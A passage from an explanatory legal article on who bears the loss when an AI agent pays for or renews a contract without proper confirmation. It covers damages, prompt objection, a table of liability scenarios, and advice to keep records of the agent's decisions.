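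Refusing to pay may reduce the bill slightly, because a US court would normally award the supplier what it lost, which is the price minus any costs it saved by not performing. A cleaning company that cancels its staff's shifts saves a lot, while a software company that closes one account saves almost nothing.

The company should object as soon as it discovers the renewal. If it uses the service for two months first, the supplier can say that the company accepted the contract by its conduct. Stern and Greenwood make a related point about customers who have a chance to correct an error and don't.

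### What a recorded confirmation changes

A record of who approved what can help or hurt the company, depending on what it shows:

| What the record shows | Effect on the payment | Effect on the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody confirmed, and no agreement required it | The company bears the loss | The contract probably binds the company |
| A manager approved the exact terms | The company bears the loss and has little to claim from the provider | The company will find it harder to argue mistake |
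| The provider promised a confirmation step, but the software skipped it | The bank still owes nothing, but the provider broke a specific promise | The supplier can still enforce the contract, but the company has a better claim against the provider |
| The bank or supplier had agreed to require confirmation and went ahead without it | The bank probably has to refund the payment | The company may be able to escape the contract |

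The third row could apply if a framework's pause let the renewal through while a manager was rejecting it. The supplier received a signed acceptance and had no way to know about the rejection. The provider's liability cap may still apply, but "as is" wording is a weaker defense against a claim that the provider broke a promise than against a complaint about general quality.

The company must act in advance to get the benefit of the last row. It can tell suppliers in writing that only a named person may accept a contract above $10,000, and that its systems will send that person's approval with the signature. A supplier that receives a signature without the approval then has reason to doubt the signature. The two companies could also agree on a confirmation call under section 10, although a court might see an unwanted renewal as a poor decision by the agent rather than an error in the document.

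The record has to cover the agent's decision as well as the payment. Ashfords recommends keeping the user's instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on, any warning signs, and the reason it did or didn't ask for confirmation. Clifford Chance warns that customers often have no contractual right to see an agent's logs. A company should negotiate that right before connecting the agent to its bank, and should keep its own copy of the approval records.
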